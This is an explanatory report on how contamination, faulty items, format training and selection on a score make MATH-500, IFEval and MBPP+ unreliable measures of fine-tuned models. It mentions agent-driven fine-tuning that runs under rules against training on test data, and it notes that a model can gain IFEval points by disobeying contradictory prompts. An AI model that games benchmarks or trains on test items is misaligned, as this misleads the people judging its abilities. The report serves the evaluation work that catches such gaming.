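# Benchmark contamination and the reliability of MATH-500, IFEval and MBPP+ as measures of fine-tuned model quality

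## What do MATH-500, IFEval and MBPP+ measure, and how are they used to judge fine-tuned models?

MATH-500, IFEval and MBPP+ are public benchmarks, or standard tests, for large language models. MATH-500 contains 500 competition mathematics problems. IFEval contains 541 writing requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. MBPP+ contains 378 short programming tasks in Python. In each case, a developer runs a model on every item, a program marks the answers, and the score is the percentage that pass.

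People who fine-tune language models often use these tests to decide whether the fine-tuning worked. If a model's MATH-500 score rises from 60 to 70 percent after fine-tuning, the model may have become better at mathematics. Whether it has depends on what the test grades, what the model saw in training, and how many attempts preceded the reported one.

### Models, fine-tuning and evaluation

Most language models begin as base models, which are trained only to continue text, not to answer questions or follow instructions. Given a question, a base model may produce an answer or another question, since either could plausibly come next.

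Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Many papers call this stage post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, a program checks each one, and training makes the correct ones more likely. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, samples several answers to the same question, compares their rewards and reinforces the better ones. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order as data preparation, then SFT, then reinforcement learning.

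Developers score a fine-tuned model with an evaluation harness, which is the software and settings that prompt the model, read its output and compute the score. One setting is the number of worked examples before the test question, with none in zero-shot prompting and a few in few-shot prompting. Another is the chat template, a set of markers added around a prompt to show which text is the user's and which is the model's. Chat models are trained with these markers and base models usually are not, so *LP-SFT* (2026), a study of a new SFT method, applies the template to its fine-tuned models and a plain format to the base models. The harness also needs a rule for answer extraction, which finds the final answer in the model's output so that it can be marked. Changing these settings can change the score even when the model stays the same.

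The last term is "optimiser", which here means any person, algorithm or AI agent that chooses training settings, data or checkpoints (saved copies of a model) by their benchmark score. Elsewhere in machine learning, the word often means the algorithm that updates a model's weights. A student who tries five learning rates and keeps the one with the best MATH-500 result is an optimiser. So is the automatic system that Liu and colleagues built, which uses a language model to propose training recipes and in the end keeps the checkpoint with the highest average score. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), AI agents handle all of the fine-tuning of a base model, under rules that forbid training on the test data or modifying the harness.

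### MATH-500

MATH-500 is a set of 500 test problems from MATH, an older dataset of competition problems with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. It was a by-product of *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper on training reward models, which score the solutions that another model writes. Human labellers marked the individual steps of those solutions as right or wrong. As the project grew, the team was collecting labels on several solutions to the same training problem and worried about overfitting to the 7,500 training problems. It therefore moved 4,500 test problems into the training set, bringing it to 12,000, and kept the other 500 for evaluation. The team drew the 500 uniformly at random and showed that their mix of subjects and difficulty levels resembles that of the full test set.

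The original experiment also used MATH-500 differently, to compare reward models. One fixed model wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, and each reward model ranked them. The best reward model ranked a correct solution first on 78.2 percent of problems. Today, a MATH-500 score usually measures the model that writes the solutions, using one answer per problem or an average over a few.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's items, or equivalents of them, in a model's training data. A model that uses the enlarged training set has trained on 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems, so its score on the full MATH test is a poor measure of how well it solves unseen problems. MATH-500 consists of the other 500 problems, so strictly speaking it can still serve as a fresh test for the same model.

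The 500 test problems and the 4,500 training problems were split at random from one pool, so a training problem can still closely resemble a test problem. Even with this split, anyone who trains on the original MATH test set, or on a dataset derived from it, trains on MATH-500 too. Careful experimenters state which problems they left out. For example, *How Low Can You Go* (2026), which applies GRPO to problems from MATH and from the school-arithmetic dataset GSM8K, notes that its training sets contain no MATH-500 problems.

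One MATH-500 item reads: "How many positive whole-number divisors does 196 have?" It belongs to number theory, one of seven subjects, and has difficulty level 3 of 5. The reference solution factorises 196 as 2² × 7². Each prime can appear zero, one or two times in a divisor, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 divisors. The prompt typically includes an instruction to put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame. The harness extracts the boxed answer and compares it with 9.

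Only the final answer is graded, so a model gets the same mark whether it reaches 9 by the argument above, by listing all the divisors or by a lucky guess. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that automatic grading accepts solutions that reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning.

Comparing answers is also difficult because the same quantity can be written in several ways. One reference answer in MATH is `40,\!000`, where the characters after the comma adjust the spacing, and a grader that compares raw text would reject 40000. Harnesses therefore standardize the notation first, or use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal. *LoopCD* (2026), a paper on a decoding method, reports both a strict accuracy and a flexible one, which comes from math_verify, a tool that accepts mathematically equivalent forms. Papers also differ in how many answers they sample per problem.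 *How Low Can You Go* reports an average over four, and *LP-SFT* samples sixteen.

### IFEval

IFEval tests whether a response obeys explicit instructions about its form. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced it with results for GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Each of its 541 prompts combines a task with one to three constraints, each based on one of 25 templates. A template is a checkable instruction with a slot to fill, such as "at least N words". Other templates concern keywords, the language of the response, or formats such as JSON.

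The first prompt in the IFEval dataset asks for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli. The summary must have at least 300 words, contain no commas and highlight at least three sections in Markdown, a simple formatting notation. The checker counts the words and highlighted sections and looks for commas, but it does not assess whether the summary is accurate. More generally, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *LIFT* that performance on the main task does not count towards the IFEval score.

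The benchmark has four official scores, because there are two ways to count and two levels of severity.

Prompt-level accuracy is the percentage of prompts for which the response satisfies every constraint. Instruction-level accuracy is the percentage of individual constraints satisfied across all prompts. Suppose a test has two prompts, the first with three constraints and the second with one. A model that breaks one constraint in the first prompt and none in the second has a prompt-level accuracy of 50 percent (1 of 2) and an instruction-level accuracy of 75 percent (3 of 4). Instruction-level accuracy is normally higher because a single broken constraint makes the whole prompt count as a failure in prompt-level accuracy.

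Strict accuracy checks the response as the model wrote it. Loose accuracy also checks edited versions of the response, which remove the first line, the last line, Markdown's bold and italic asterisks, or any combination of these. The constraint counts as satisfied if any version passes. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a response that opens with a friendly sentence and then supplies valid JSON. It fails the strict check because the response as a whole is not valid JSON, but it passes the loose one. Loose accuracy is never lower than strict accuracy, because the unedited response is always one of the versions checked.

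An "IFEval score" is therefore ambiguous. The *Thinking Intervention* paper reports prompt-level strict accuracy, while *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports the average of all four. Readers comparing two papers need to check which figure each one uses.

### MBPP+

MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) contains about 1,000 crowdsourced programming tasks for beginners. Each task has a description in plain English, a reference solution and three tests. Each test is a line of code that runs the function being tested on some input and raises an error if the result is wrong. MBPP+, a later version from the EvalPlus project, keeps 378 of the tasks. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) reports that MBPP+ increased the number of tests 35-fold.

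One task reads: "Write a function to find the shared elements from the given two lists." The prompt also includes a test, which shows that the function must be named `similar_elements` and should return 4 and 5 for the inputs (3, 4, 5, 6) and (5, 7, 4, 10). The harness runs all the task's tests on the model's program, which must pass every one. With only three tests, a faulty program has a fair chance of passing. A function that crashes when one list is empty would pass all three of the original tests for this task, because none of them contains an empty list. The larger test set is meant to catch such errors.

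The usual metric is pass@1, the share of tasks that a single sampled answer solves. If a harness samples n programs for a task and c of them pass, the estimate for that task is c/n, and the benchmark score is the average of these fractions over the 378 tasks. Many papers generate one program per task with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Pass@1 is then the share of these programs that pass. *Recurrent Self-Improvement* (2026) and *LoopCD* both use this method. *LP-SFT* reports both pass@1 and pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten samples passes, which is always at least as high as pass@1.

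MBPP scores from different papers may cover different sets of tasks. *LoopCD* reports "MBPP" and "MBPP+" scores on the same 378 tasks, using the original tests for the first and the extended tests for the second. *SAPO* (2026) uses "MBPP" for the original dataset, which has 500 test problems.

### Why fine-tuners use the three together

The first reason to use these three benchmarks is their low cost. A program marks all 1,419 items, so nobody has to pay for human judges or a second language model. The items are also public, and common harnesses already support them. The benchmarks cover three skills that fine-tuners commonly want to improve: mathematics, following instructions and writing code. Training data tends to come in the same three kinds, so each benchmark directly tests the effect of one part of the data.

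Chew, Hemachandra and colleagues (2026), in *BoLT*, show how far this can go. Their work is a testbed for search algorithms, and one of its problems is to find the best mixture of fine-tuning data. The model is the pretrained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. The data are synthetic examples of instruction following, mathematics and code, and training has two stages of about five million tokens each. In each stage the optimiser decides what proportion of the examples comes from each source. The quantity to maximise is the unweighted mean,

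(IFEval + MATH-500 + MBPP+) / 3,

with instruction-level strict accuracy for IFEval, four worked examples and the math_verify marker for MATH-500, and pass@1 for MBPP+. Chew and colleagues measured many real mixtures and then fitted a small neural network that predicts the three scores for any other mixture, so that researchers can test search algorithms without training a language model each time. The fit used 5,931 data points. At one answer per item, that comes to more than eight million marked answers, which would be out of the question with human judges.

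The mean also hides a trade-off between IFEval and MATH-500. In the fitted network's predictions, the mixtures that do best on one are not those that do best on the other, so the optimiser has to balance the two. MBPP+ conflicts less with either. Averaging gives a point on IFEval the same weight as a point on MATH-500, which is the experimenter's choice rather than a fact about quality.

Other work uses the benchmarks for different purposes. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) fine-tunes models on mathematics, then uses MATH-500 to measure their improvement in mathematics and IFEval to check whether they have kept their general abilities. The study trains with each candidate learning rate three times and picks the rate with the best mean result on the target task. For mathematics, it therefore uses the same 500 problems to choose the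 learning rate and to produce the reported score. It does not use the IFEval results to choose the rate.

Some researchers use only one or two of the three benchmarks, alongside others. *Learning Not to Interfere* (Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues, 2026) studies how to merge several fine-tuned models into one, and measures instruction following with IFEval, code with MBPP+ and mathematics with GSM8K. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a team of AI agents fine-tuned a base model over 104 hours. The agents could see IFEval scores and optimise for them, but IFBench, another test of instruction following, stayed hidden from them until the end. IFBench served as a control benchmark, meaning a second test of the same skill that shows whether a gain on the first carries over.

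### Four ways a score can mislead

A model's score on one of these benchmarks may rise without the model getting better, for any of four reasons. The divisor problem from MATH-500 can illustrate all four.

Faulty items are the simplest case. If the answer key listed 8 when the correct answer was 9, every model that answered 9 would lose a mark, and any model that answered 8 would gain one. The fault may lie in the question (ambiguous or incomplete), in the reference answer, or in the checker that compares a model's answer with the reference. It exists before anyone trains a model and affects everyone who uses the benchmark, though not always equally.

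Leaked content is contamination in the sense defined above. The training data may contain the problem word for word, so that the model can recall the answer, 9, without counting anything. The data may also contain a semantic duplicate, which is a differently worded item that a model can learn from well enough to solve the test item. An example is "In how many ways can 196 be written as an ordered product of two positive integers?" Each divisor of 196 gives exactly one such product, so the method is the same and the answer is again 9. Soft contamination is contamination by semantic duplicates rather than verbatim copies. Developers try to prevent leaks by decontamination, which means searching the training data for benchmark items and removing them. A search for matching strings of words would find a copy of the divisor problem but could easily miss the question about products.

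Training on a test's format or task type can raise a score even if no test items have leaked. A base model may correctly work out that 196 has nine divisors but fail the item because it does not box the answer or because it runs on into another question. A little fine-tuning on any boxed answers fixes this and raises the score without improving the model's mathematics. The equivalent for IFEval is practice on the same constraint templates with different numbers and topics. Goldstein and colleagues describe recent training methods that reuse programmatic checkers like IFEval's as RLVR rewards. The model does learn to satisfy the practiced constraints, such as leaving out commas, but its higher score does not show that it has become better at following instructions in general.

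An optimiser selects on the score when it compares many candidates and keeps the one that scores highest. A checkpoint's measured score can be written as s = q + e, where q is its true ability on this kind of task and e is chance error, which averages zero. If twenty checkpoints have exactly the same q, the one with the highest s is the one with the largest e, perhaps because it guessed the divisor problem and a few others correctly. Each measurement is unbiased on its own, but the highest of the twenty, which the optimiser reports, is too high on average. Selection also favours anything else that raises the score. If one training set contains leaked problems or teaches the boxed format especially well, a search by MATH-500 score will tend to choose it, even when nobody involved knows about the leak.

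## Are the questions, reference answers and checkers correct?

Researchers have documented faults in MBPP+ and IFEval, some of which make an item impossible to pass. MATH-500 may have faults too, but nobody appears to have published an error rate for its reference answers.

### MBPP+

MBPP+ inherited its tasks from MBPP, and some of MBPP's mistakes came with them. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, a paper introducing a family of code models, discuss an MBPP task with both a wrong test and weak ones. The task is to check whether all dictionaries in a list are empty. (A dictionary is a Python collection of labelled values, written in curly brackets.) One solution takes a single line:

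`def empty_dit(list1): return all(not d for d in list1)`

This function returns True if every element of the list is empty. Lozhkov and colleagues consider it wrong because the task concerns only dictionaries. Given `[{}, {}, [1]]`, it returns False because the list `[1]` is not empty, but the answer should be True because both dictionaries are empty. None of the task's three original tests catches the error.

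The second test also has the wrong expected answer. Its input is `[{1,2}, {}, {}]`, and `{1,2}` is a set, another Python type that uses curly brackets. If only dictionaries count, the function should return True, but the test expects False. (The paper prints the expected value as True, but its explanation works only with False. With True, the one-line solution would fail this test and a correct solution would pass.) A program that follows the description exactly therefore fails the task, while the faulty one-liner passes.

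The number of tasks has fallen as people found such problems. MBPP's own cleaned-up subset has 427 tasks, and the first version of MBPP+ used 399 of those. On 17 April 2024, EvalPlus cut the set to the present 378 by removing 21 tasks with wrong tests inherited from MBPP. EvalPlus also improved its oracle, which determines the correct output for each test, and told users to expect pass@1 to rise by about four points.

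Much of that rise could come from the smaller denominator. A model that passed 70 percent of the 399 tasks but none of the 21 broken ones would pass 74 percent of the remaining 378. Scores from the 399-task version, including those in the StarCoder 2 paper, are therefore not comparable with current ones. In June 2024 the project also corrected the reference solutions to three tasks.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found more problems while studying programs that pass MBPP's original tests but fail the extended ones. They wanted to count these programs as wrong, which makes sense only if the extended tests are right. They collected at least 50 programs per task from each of several models, and removed two groups of tasks from their analysis.

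The first group contains 28 tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model wrote it. Stroebl and colleagues traced most of these failures to `np.allclose`, which MBPP+ used to compare numerical outputs. The function raised an error on very large numbers, so a correct program would fail.

The second group contains 29 tasks on which some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. This is suspicious because the extended tests are supposed to be more thorough, but neither set is necessarily wrong, since the extended tests could lack a case that the original tests cover.

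The paper gives two different counts of the tasks that remained. Its text gives a final set of 350, which is 378 minus only the first group. A figure caption gives 321, which also subtracts the 29 tasks in the second group. The analysis in that figure seems to have used 321 tasks, because the caption also gives 150 tasks for HumanEval+, a similar coding benchmark, and this matches its 164 tasks minus the 14 that Stroebl and colleagues excluded for the same kind of disagreement. They report that leaving out the 29 MBPP+ tasks did not significantly change their results.

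Other tasks are ambiguous rather than broken. Task 594 is to find the difference between the first even and the first odd number in a list. GPT-3.5 wrote a program that returns the absolute difference, which fails the extended tests because they require a signed one. Task 7 is to find all words of at least four characters in a text. GPT-3.5's program splits the text at spaces, so on an extended test that ends with "long" and a full stop, it returns "long." instead of "long". Stroebl and colleagues class both programs as incorrect, but the one-sentence task descriptions don't specify whether the difference should be signed or whether punctuation should be removed. A model that has learned MBPP's conventions has an advantage on such tasks over one that only programs well.

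In *MHPP*, Dai, Lu and colleagues (2024) examined errors that models such as GPT-4 made on the original MBPP test set and attributed 18.82 percent of them to faults like these in the benchmark. Unclear descriptions accounted for 10.59 percent of the errors, and missing constraints or incorrect tests for 8.23 percent. For a model that fails one task in five, the combined share would amount to just under 4 percent of all tasks. These figures don't apply directly to MBPP+, which has left out some of the faulty tasks.

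### IFEval

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, corrected IFEval before building a harder benchmark, IFEval++, from it. They found the faults through manual review and reports from other users. They list 49 corrected prompts out of IFEval's 541, or 9 percent.

| Fault | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The checker requires English, but the prompt does not mention it | 29 | A critique in capital letters only |
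| The checker requires two different responses, but the prompt just asks for two | 4 | Two jokes about rockets |
| The checker requires an exact number, but the prompt sets a minimum | 1 | "At least 5 sections" |
| The prompt allows one language only but requires words from another | 3 | A joke in Swahili containing "thursday" and "amalgamation" |
| The prompt contradicts the checker's settings | 5 | At least six uses of a letter, against fewer than six |
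| The prompt contains a misleading typing error | 1 | "Exactly 6 asterisks", followed by seven |
| No response can satisfy all the constraints | 6 | Repeat a text that contains commas, but use no commas |

The largest group probably has little effect on scores. A model asked in English will nearly always answer in English, so it meets the unstated condition anyway. Similarly, few models would tell the same joke twice.

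The five contradictions are more serious. One prompt asks for a template in which the letter o appears at least six times, but the checker is set to "less than" six. It therefore fails a response that follows the prompt with eight o's and passes one with only three. Dong and colleagues repaired these items by rewriting the prompts to match the checker, so the corrected prompt in this case asks for fewer than six o's.

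No response can pass the six prompts with incompatible constraints. One requires the model to write the plot of a story without using commas and to begin by repeating the whole request word for word, but the request contains commas. Dong and colleagues removed the ban on commas from this prompt.

They also found a bug in the checking code. One prompt requires the character # at least four times, but the function that counts letters accepted only a to z. The prompt was reasonable, so in this case they changed the function to accept any character.

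Scores on the corrected prompts, such as the 95.9 percent that Dong and colleagues report for GPT-5, are not strictly comparable with scores on the original prompts. The list of 49 may be incomplete, since it came from manual review and user reports.

### MATH-500

There is much less evidence about MATH-500. The most relevant audit covered a different dataset that also draws on MATH. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) searched several benchmarks for mislabelled items, using a statistical method that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. One of the benchmarks was RM-Bench, which tests reward models. Each of its mathematics items has a question from MATH and two GPT-4o solutions, one that matched the reference answer and one that did not.

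One flagged item asks for the fraction equal to 0.72666…, where only the 6 repeats. The correct answer is 109/150, but the solution that RM-Bench labels as correct gives 242/333, which is 0.726726…. That would be right if all three digits repeated, so the error may be in the question's notation rather than the solution's arithmetic.

Another item is to find all possible values of x² + 5x + 6 given that x² − 5x + 6 < 0. The inequality holds for x strictly between 2 and 3, so the values lie strictly between 20 and 30. The solution that RM-Bench labels as correct includes 20. Here the answer in MATH may have been right, and the error may have arisen when RM-Bench's makers compared GPT-4o's solutions with it.

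These cases show how errors can enter a dataset based on MATH, but they do not give an error rate for MATH-500. The audit does not identify either problem as one of the 500, and some of the errors may appear only in RM-Bench.

Indirect evidence suggests that few MATH-500 reference answers are impossible to match. An undated note by tongyx361, *Dataset: MATH500*, reports that versions of DeepSeekMath-7B, a small model from 2024, matched the reference answer on more than 99 percent of the problems when given up to 1,024 attempts at each. If a reference answer were badly garbled, even that many attempts would probably not match it. But the result is little help in detecting reference answers that are wrong in a plausible way. If the reference answer to the divisor problem were 8 instead of 9, a model would very likely give 8 at least once in 1,024 attempts.

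A proper audit would not be difficult. Vendrow et al. (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks, though not MATH-500. They gave each question to several leading models and checked by hand every question where at least one model disagreed with the reference answer. They then corrected wrong answers and removed badly written questions. This method gives only a lower bound on the number of faults, because it misses faulty questions where every model agrees with the reference answer.

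*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted audit of FrontierMath, a benchmark that includes much harder mathematics, led its makers to revise 135 of 350 problems and remove another 12, together 42 percent of the total. The Leipzig project also corrected four answers in its own benchmark while testing models on it, and GPT-5.5 Pro had already given three of the new answers. Neither result provides an estimate of the error rate in MATH-500, whose problems are easier and have had far more users, but they show that a strong model may be right when it disagrees with a reference answer.

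### What faults do to a score

Faulty items put a ceiling on the score. Suppose a benchmark has N items. No answer can pass u of them, and another w can be passed only with a wrong answer. A model that always answers correctly then scores

(N − u − w) / N.

A model can score higher only by giving wrong answers that the key marks as correct, and even then its score cannot exceed (N − u) / N.

For the original IFEval, N is 541, u is 6 and w is 5, if all five contradictions are as direct as the one about the letter o. A model that obeys every instruction it can would score 98.0 percent on prompt-level accuracy, and no model could exceed 98.9 percent. GPT-5's 95.9 percent on the corrected prompts means it failed about 22 of them. For a model at that level, the eleven faulty prompts in the original would account for a large part of the gap to a perfect score.

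The maximum possible score on MBPP+ is less certain. If all 28 tasks in the first group that Stroebl and colleagues removed are impossible to pass, no model can score above 92.6 percent (350 of 378). If the original and extended tests also contradict each other on all 29 tasks in the second group, the maximum falls to 84.9 percent. That figure is probably too low, since those disagreements may have other causes. EvalPlus may also have repaired some of the tests since 2024. Nobody can calculate the maximum for MATH-500 without an audit, but each faulty item would lower a correct model's score by 0.2 points.

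These faults matter little when scores are well below the ceiling. If fine-tuning raises a model's pass rate on the 350 sound tasks by ten points, its score on all 378 rises by 9.3 points, so the broken tasks shrink the measured gain slightly but do not create a false one.

Near the maximum score, a gain may mean that the model has learned errors in the answer key. Its training data may have included the test items with their reference answers, or RLVR may have used a checker with the same mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues found that on GSM8K and SVAMP, another set of school-level word problems, the percentage of faulty questions was higher than leading models' reported error rates, so the models must have received credit for some faulty questions. Memorised answers would explain this, but a model could also read an ambiguous question the same way as its author did.

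Faulty questions don't explain every error. Leading models still failed some simple questions after Vendrow and colleagues removed the faulty ones.

A model can raise its IFEval score by behaving worse, as the benchmark's five contradictory prompts show most clearly. A fine-tuned model that starts to pass all five gains 0.9 points in prompt-level accuracy by disobeying the instructions in those prompts.

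## Has MATH-500 leaked into training data?

MATH-500 questions have almost certainly leaked into the training data of Qwen2.5, a family of open models Alibaba released in September 2024. Many studies of mathematical fine-tuning start from these models. The base models can reproduce many of the questions when given the opening words. It is much less clear how many points the leak added to their scores.

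### Completing a question from its opening words

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models remember the questions by cutting each problem off after 40, 60 or 80 percent of its length. The model receives the first part as plain text and continues it with greedy decoding. The paper measures how often the continuation matches the rest of the question word for word, and how often it contains the correct final answer.

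One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only these words, Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", which is the rest of the real problem. It then worked out the correct answer, 7 (n must divide 24, which has seven divisors greater than 1). Llama3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, completed the same opening as a different question, about positive divisors, with five answer options. Nothing in the opening suggests 2²⁴, so a model that had not been trained on the problem would be very unlikely to produce it.

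The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems that three base models completed exactly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B with further training on mathematical text.

| Share of the problem shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 39.2 | 8.2 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| 80% | 65.8 | 40.2 | 17.8 |

Given the first 60 percent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 273 of the 500 problems and Llama3.1-8B completed 19. For comparison, Wu and colleagues ran the same test on 100 problems from the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which was released after all three models. None of the models completed any of those problems.

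Qwen3, the next generation, gave similar results. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, the base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters completed 21.8, 32.0 and 43.6 percent of MATH-500. The post-trained versions completed 5.2 to 7.4 percent. Chew and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter base model for *BoLT*.

These rates would be weaker evidence of a leak if the endings of MATH-500 problems were easy to guess. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often the test gives false alarms by running it on seven open models with 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American school competition. Given the first 40 or 60 percent of a problem, the models never completed it exactly. Given the first 80 percent, they did so 8.6 percent of the time, because AIME problems often end in a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left.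 The last row of the table is therefore weaker evidence than the other two.

When MATH-500 problems are cut at 60 percent of their length, 36 percent of them have eight words or fewer left, so a model could sometimes guess the ending. Lucky guesses may account for much of Llama3.1-8B's 3.8 percent, but they are very unlikely to explain 54.6 percent.

Anand also discounted endings that any model could guess by counting a problem only if a model came close to the original wording and models from other families mostly did not. At 60 percent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still recalled 11.4 percent of MATH-500 by this measure, while none of the five models outside its family exceeded 1.6 percent.

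### What the completions cannot show

An exact completion is strong evidence that the question was in the training data, but it doesn't show how often it appeared there. Qwen3's completion rate doubled between the 4-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models, although the two probably trained on much the same text. The rate also fell sharply after post-training, which cannot undo earlier exposure. It therefore depends on how well a model can reproduce a question as well as on how often the question appeared in its training data.

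It is also uncertain whether the training data included the solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the correct answer to 53.6 percent of the problems when shown only 60 percent of each one. It may have memorized the answers, but it could also have recalled the rest of each question and then solved it, as Qwen2.5-7B seems to have done with 2²⁴.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves 72.2 percent of MATH-500 when it sees the full problems. At that rate, if it solved only the truncated problems whose text it completes exactly, 54.6 percent of the total, it would score about 39 percent (0.546 × 0.722). Its actual score on the truncated problems is about 14 points higher. The difference could come from remembered answers, from the recalled problems being easier than average, or from inexact completions that lead to the same answer. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct got 15.0 percent of the same truncated problems right, about a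 third of its score on the full ones.

Wu and colleagues contrast the 53.6 percent with 2.4 percent for the Llama3.1-8B base model. This comparison is weak evidence because that model answered only 1.6 percent of the full problems in the same set-up, so its score could hardly fall.

The number of points gained is harder still to estimate, since a model might have solved a leaked problem anyway. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) estimates that at most 214 of a base model's 393 correct MATH-500 answers may be contaminated, apparently by applying the 54.6 percent to the 393. But the number could be higher if the problems the model recalls are mostly ones it gets right. The number it got right only because of the leak could also be far lower. A proper measurement would compare two models whose training data differs only in the leaked questions,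 which nobody outside Alibaba can do for Qwen2.5.

Wu and colleagues ran their audit to explain why reinforcement learning with random rewards had raised Qwen models' MATH-500 scores. They attribute the gains to the leak, but *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gains in Llama models, which suggests that the leak is not the whole explanation.

### Searching open corpora

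Where training data are public, researchers can look for the questions directly. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search engine that finds exact strings in many terabytes of text, and used it to check 24 benchmarks. For each question, they take every 50-character string that begins at the start of a word, and compute

η = (strings that occur in the corpus) / (all strings taken from the question).

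A question counts as "dirty" if η is at least 80 percent, "clean" if it is below 20 percent, and "suspicious" in between. For mathematics, the search uses only the question, because a short answer such as 9 appears in many unrelated texts.

The divisor problem, "How many positive whole-number divisors does 196 have?", has 54 characters and so yields two strings, one starting at "How" and one at "many". The problem counts as dirty only if the corpus contains both. If the only copy on the web had "whole number" without the hyphen, neither string would match and the problem would count as clean. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss copies with small differences in the text. It is especially likely to miss copies of mathematics problems, because websites write the same formula in different ways.

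A public web page, Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, lists the percentage of dirty questions in eight corpora. For MATH-500 it is 0.6 percent in the Pile, a collection of text up to 2020, and 3.2 percent in DCLM-baseline, a filtered set of web pages up to 2022. In six crawls of the web from 2025 it ranges from 0.6 to 8.2 percent, or from 3 to 41 problems. (For MBPP it never exceeds 1.8 percent.)

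Leaked questions usually come with their answers. Across all the benchmarks Xu and colleagues checked, 82.6 percent of the dirty questions in DCLM-baseline appeared together with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format. In the first of the 2025 crawls, the share was 58 percent. The researchers do not give a separate figure for MATH-500.

These low rates are compatible with the 54.6 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B because they describe different texts. Alibaba has not released Qwen's training data, so nobody outside the company can search it. The six crawls from 2025 are too recent to have been part of it, so only the Pile and DCLM-baseline could indicate what it contains. Both are general collections, whereas Qwen2.5-Math trained on more than a trillion tokens chosen for their mathematical content, including web pages, exam questions, books and code repositories.

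Anand searched the public training data of OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. He took 25 consecutive words from the middle of each of the 219 MATH-500 questions that were long enough. He found 35.2 percent of these passages in OLMo 2's training corpus but only 6.8 percent in DCLM-baseline, which is general web text. Most of the copies were therefore in data selected for mathematics. If Qwen's corpus is similar, a search of general web text would miss most of the leak.

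### What Qwen's developers report

*Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), published by Qwen's developers, states that 31.7 percent of MATH test problems share a sequence of 13 tokens with the training data for Qwen2, the generation before Qwen2.5. The developers consider most of these matches false positives because common equations and phrases recur in unrelated problems.

Qwen2-72B-Instruct scored 69.0 percent on the whole test set and 74.6 percent on the problems without any overlap. If leaked problems had raised the overall score, it would probably be the higher of the two. However, longer problems are more likely to contain a match and may also be harder, so the comparison does not rule out that leakage raised the score.

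Such percentages depend heavily on the matching rule. Meta's report on its own models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), counts a problem as contaminated if a certain share of its tokens belong to 8-token sequences that also appear in the training data. By this rule, only 1 percent of MATH is contaminated, with no estimated effect on the score. A lower threshold flags far more of MATH, but still with no estimated gain.

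In *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say they removed training texts that overlapped with MATH and other benchmarks. They searched for 13-token matches after stripping out punctuation and symbols. To count as contaminated, a text also had to share more than 60 percent of its wording with the test item, in the same order.

The completion test suggests that many MATH-500 questions got past the 13-word filter. Short questions probably account for some of these, since a nine-word question like the divisor problem cannot contain a 13-word match. But they can explain only part of the leak, because Anand counts 154 MATH-500 problems too short to contain a 15-word passage, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 273. Some of the exposure came earlier, since Alibaba built this model on Qwen2.5-7B, which already completes 21.2 percent of the questions.

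Yang and colleagues also found that a "significant proportion" of the problems in MATH's own training set closely resemble test problems. One training problem asks for the remainder when 1 + 2 + … + 10 is divided by 8, and a test problem asks the same with 9. The two are semantic duplicates, though their answers differ (7 and 1). Yang and colleagues removed such problems from their data because they could compromise the evaluation. Anyone who fine-tunes on the standard MATH training set without a similar filter trains on these near-duplicates.

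More recent papers have found the same overlap. *Concise-9B* (2026), which trains a model to reason more briefly, had to exclude test problems that overlapped with its training problems, and many of these were near-duplicates from MATH. *LARK* (2026), a paper on choosing fine-tuning data, compares MATH-500 with 5,000 problems from NuminaMath, a large public collection. It reports no exact copies and 31 near-matches, some of which have the same wording with different numbers. *LARK* does not count these as contamination, because the training and test problems in each pair have different answers. At least some of them would count as contamination by the standard that Yang and colleagues applied.

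### Newer models

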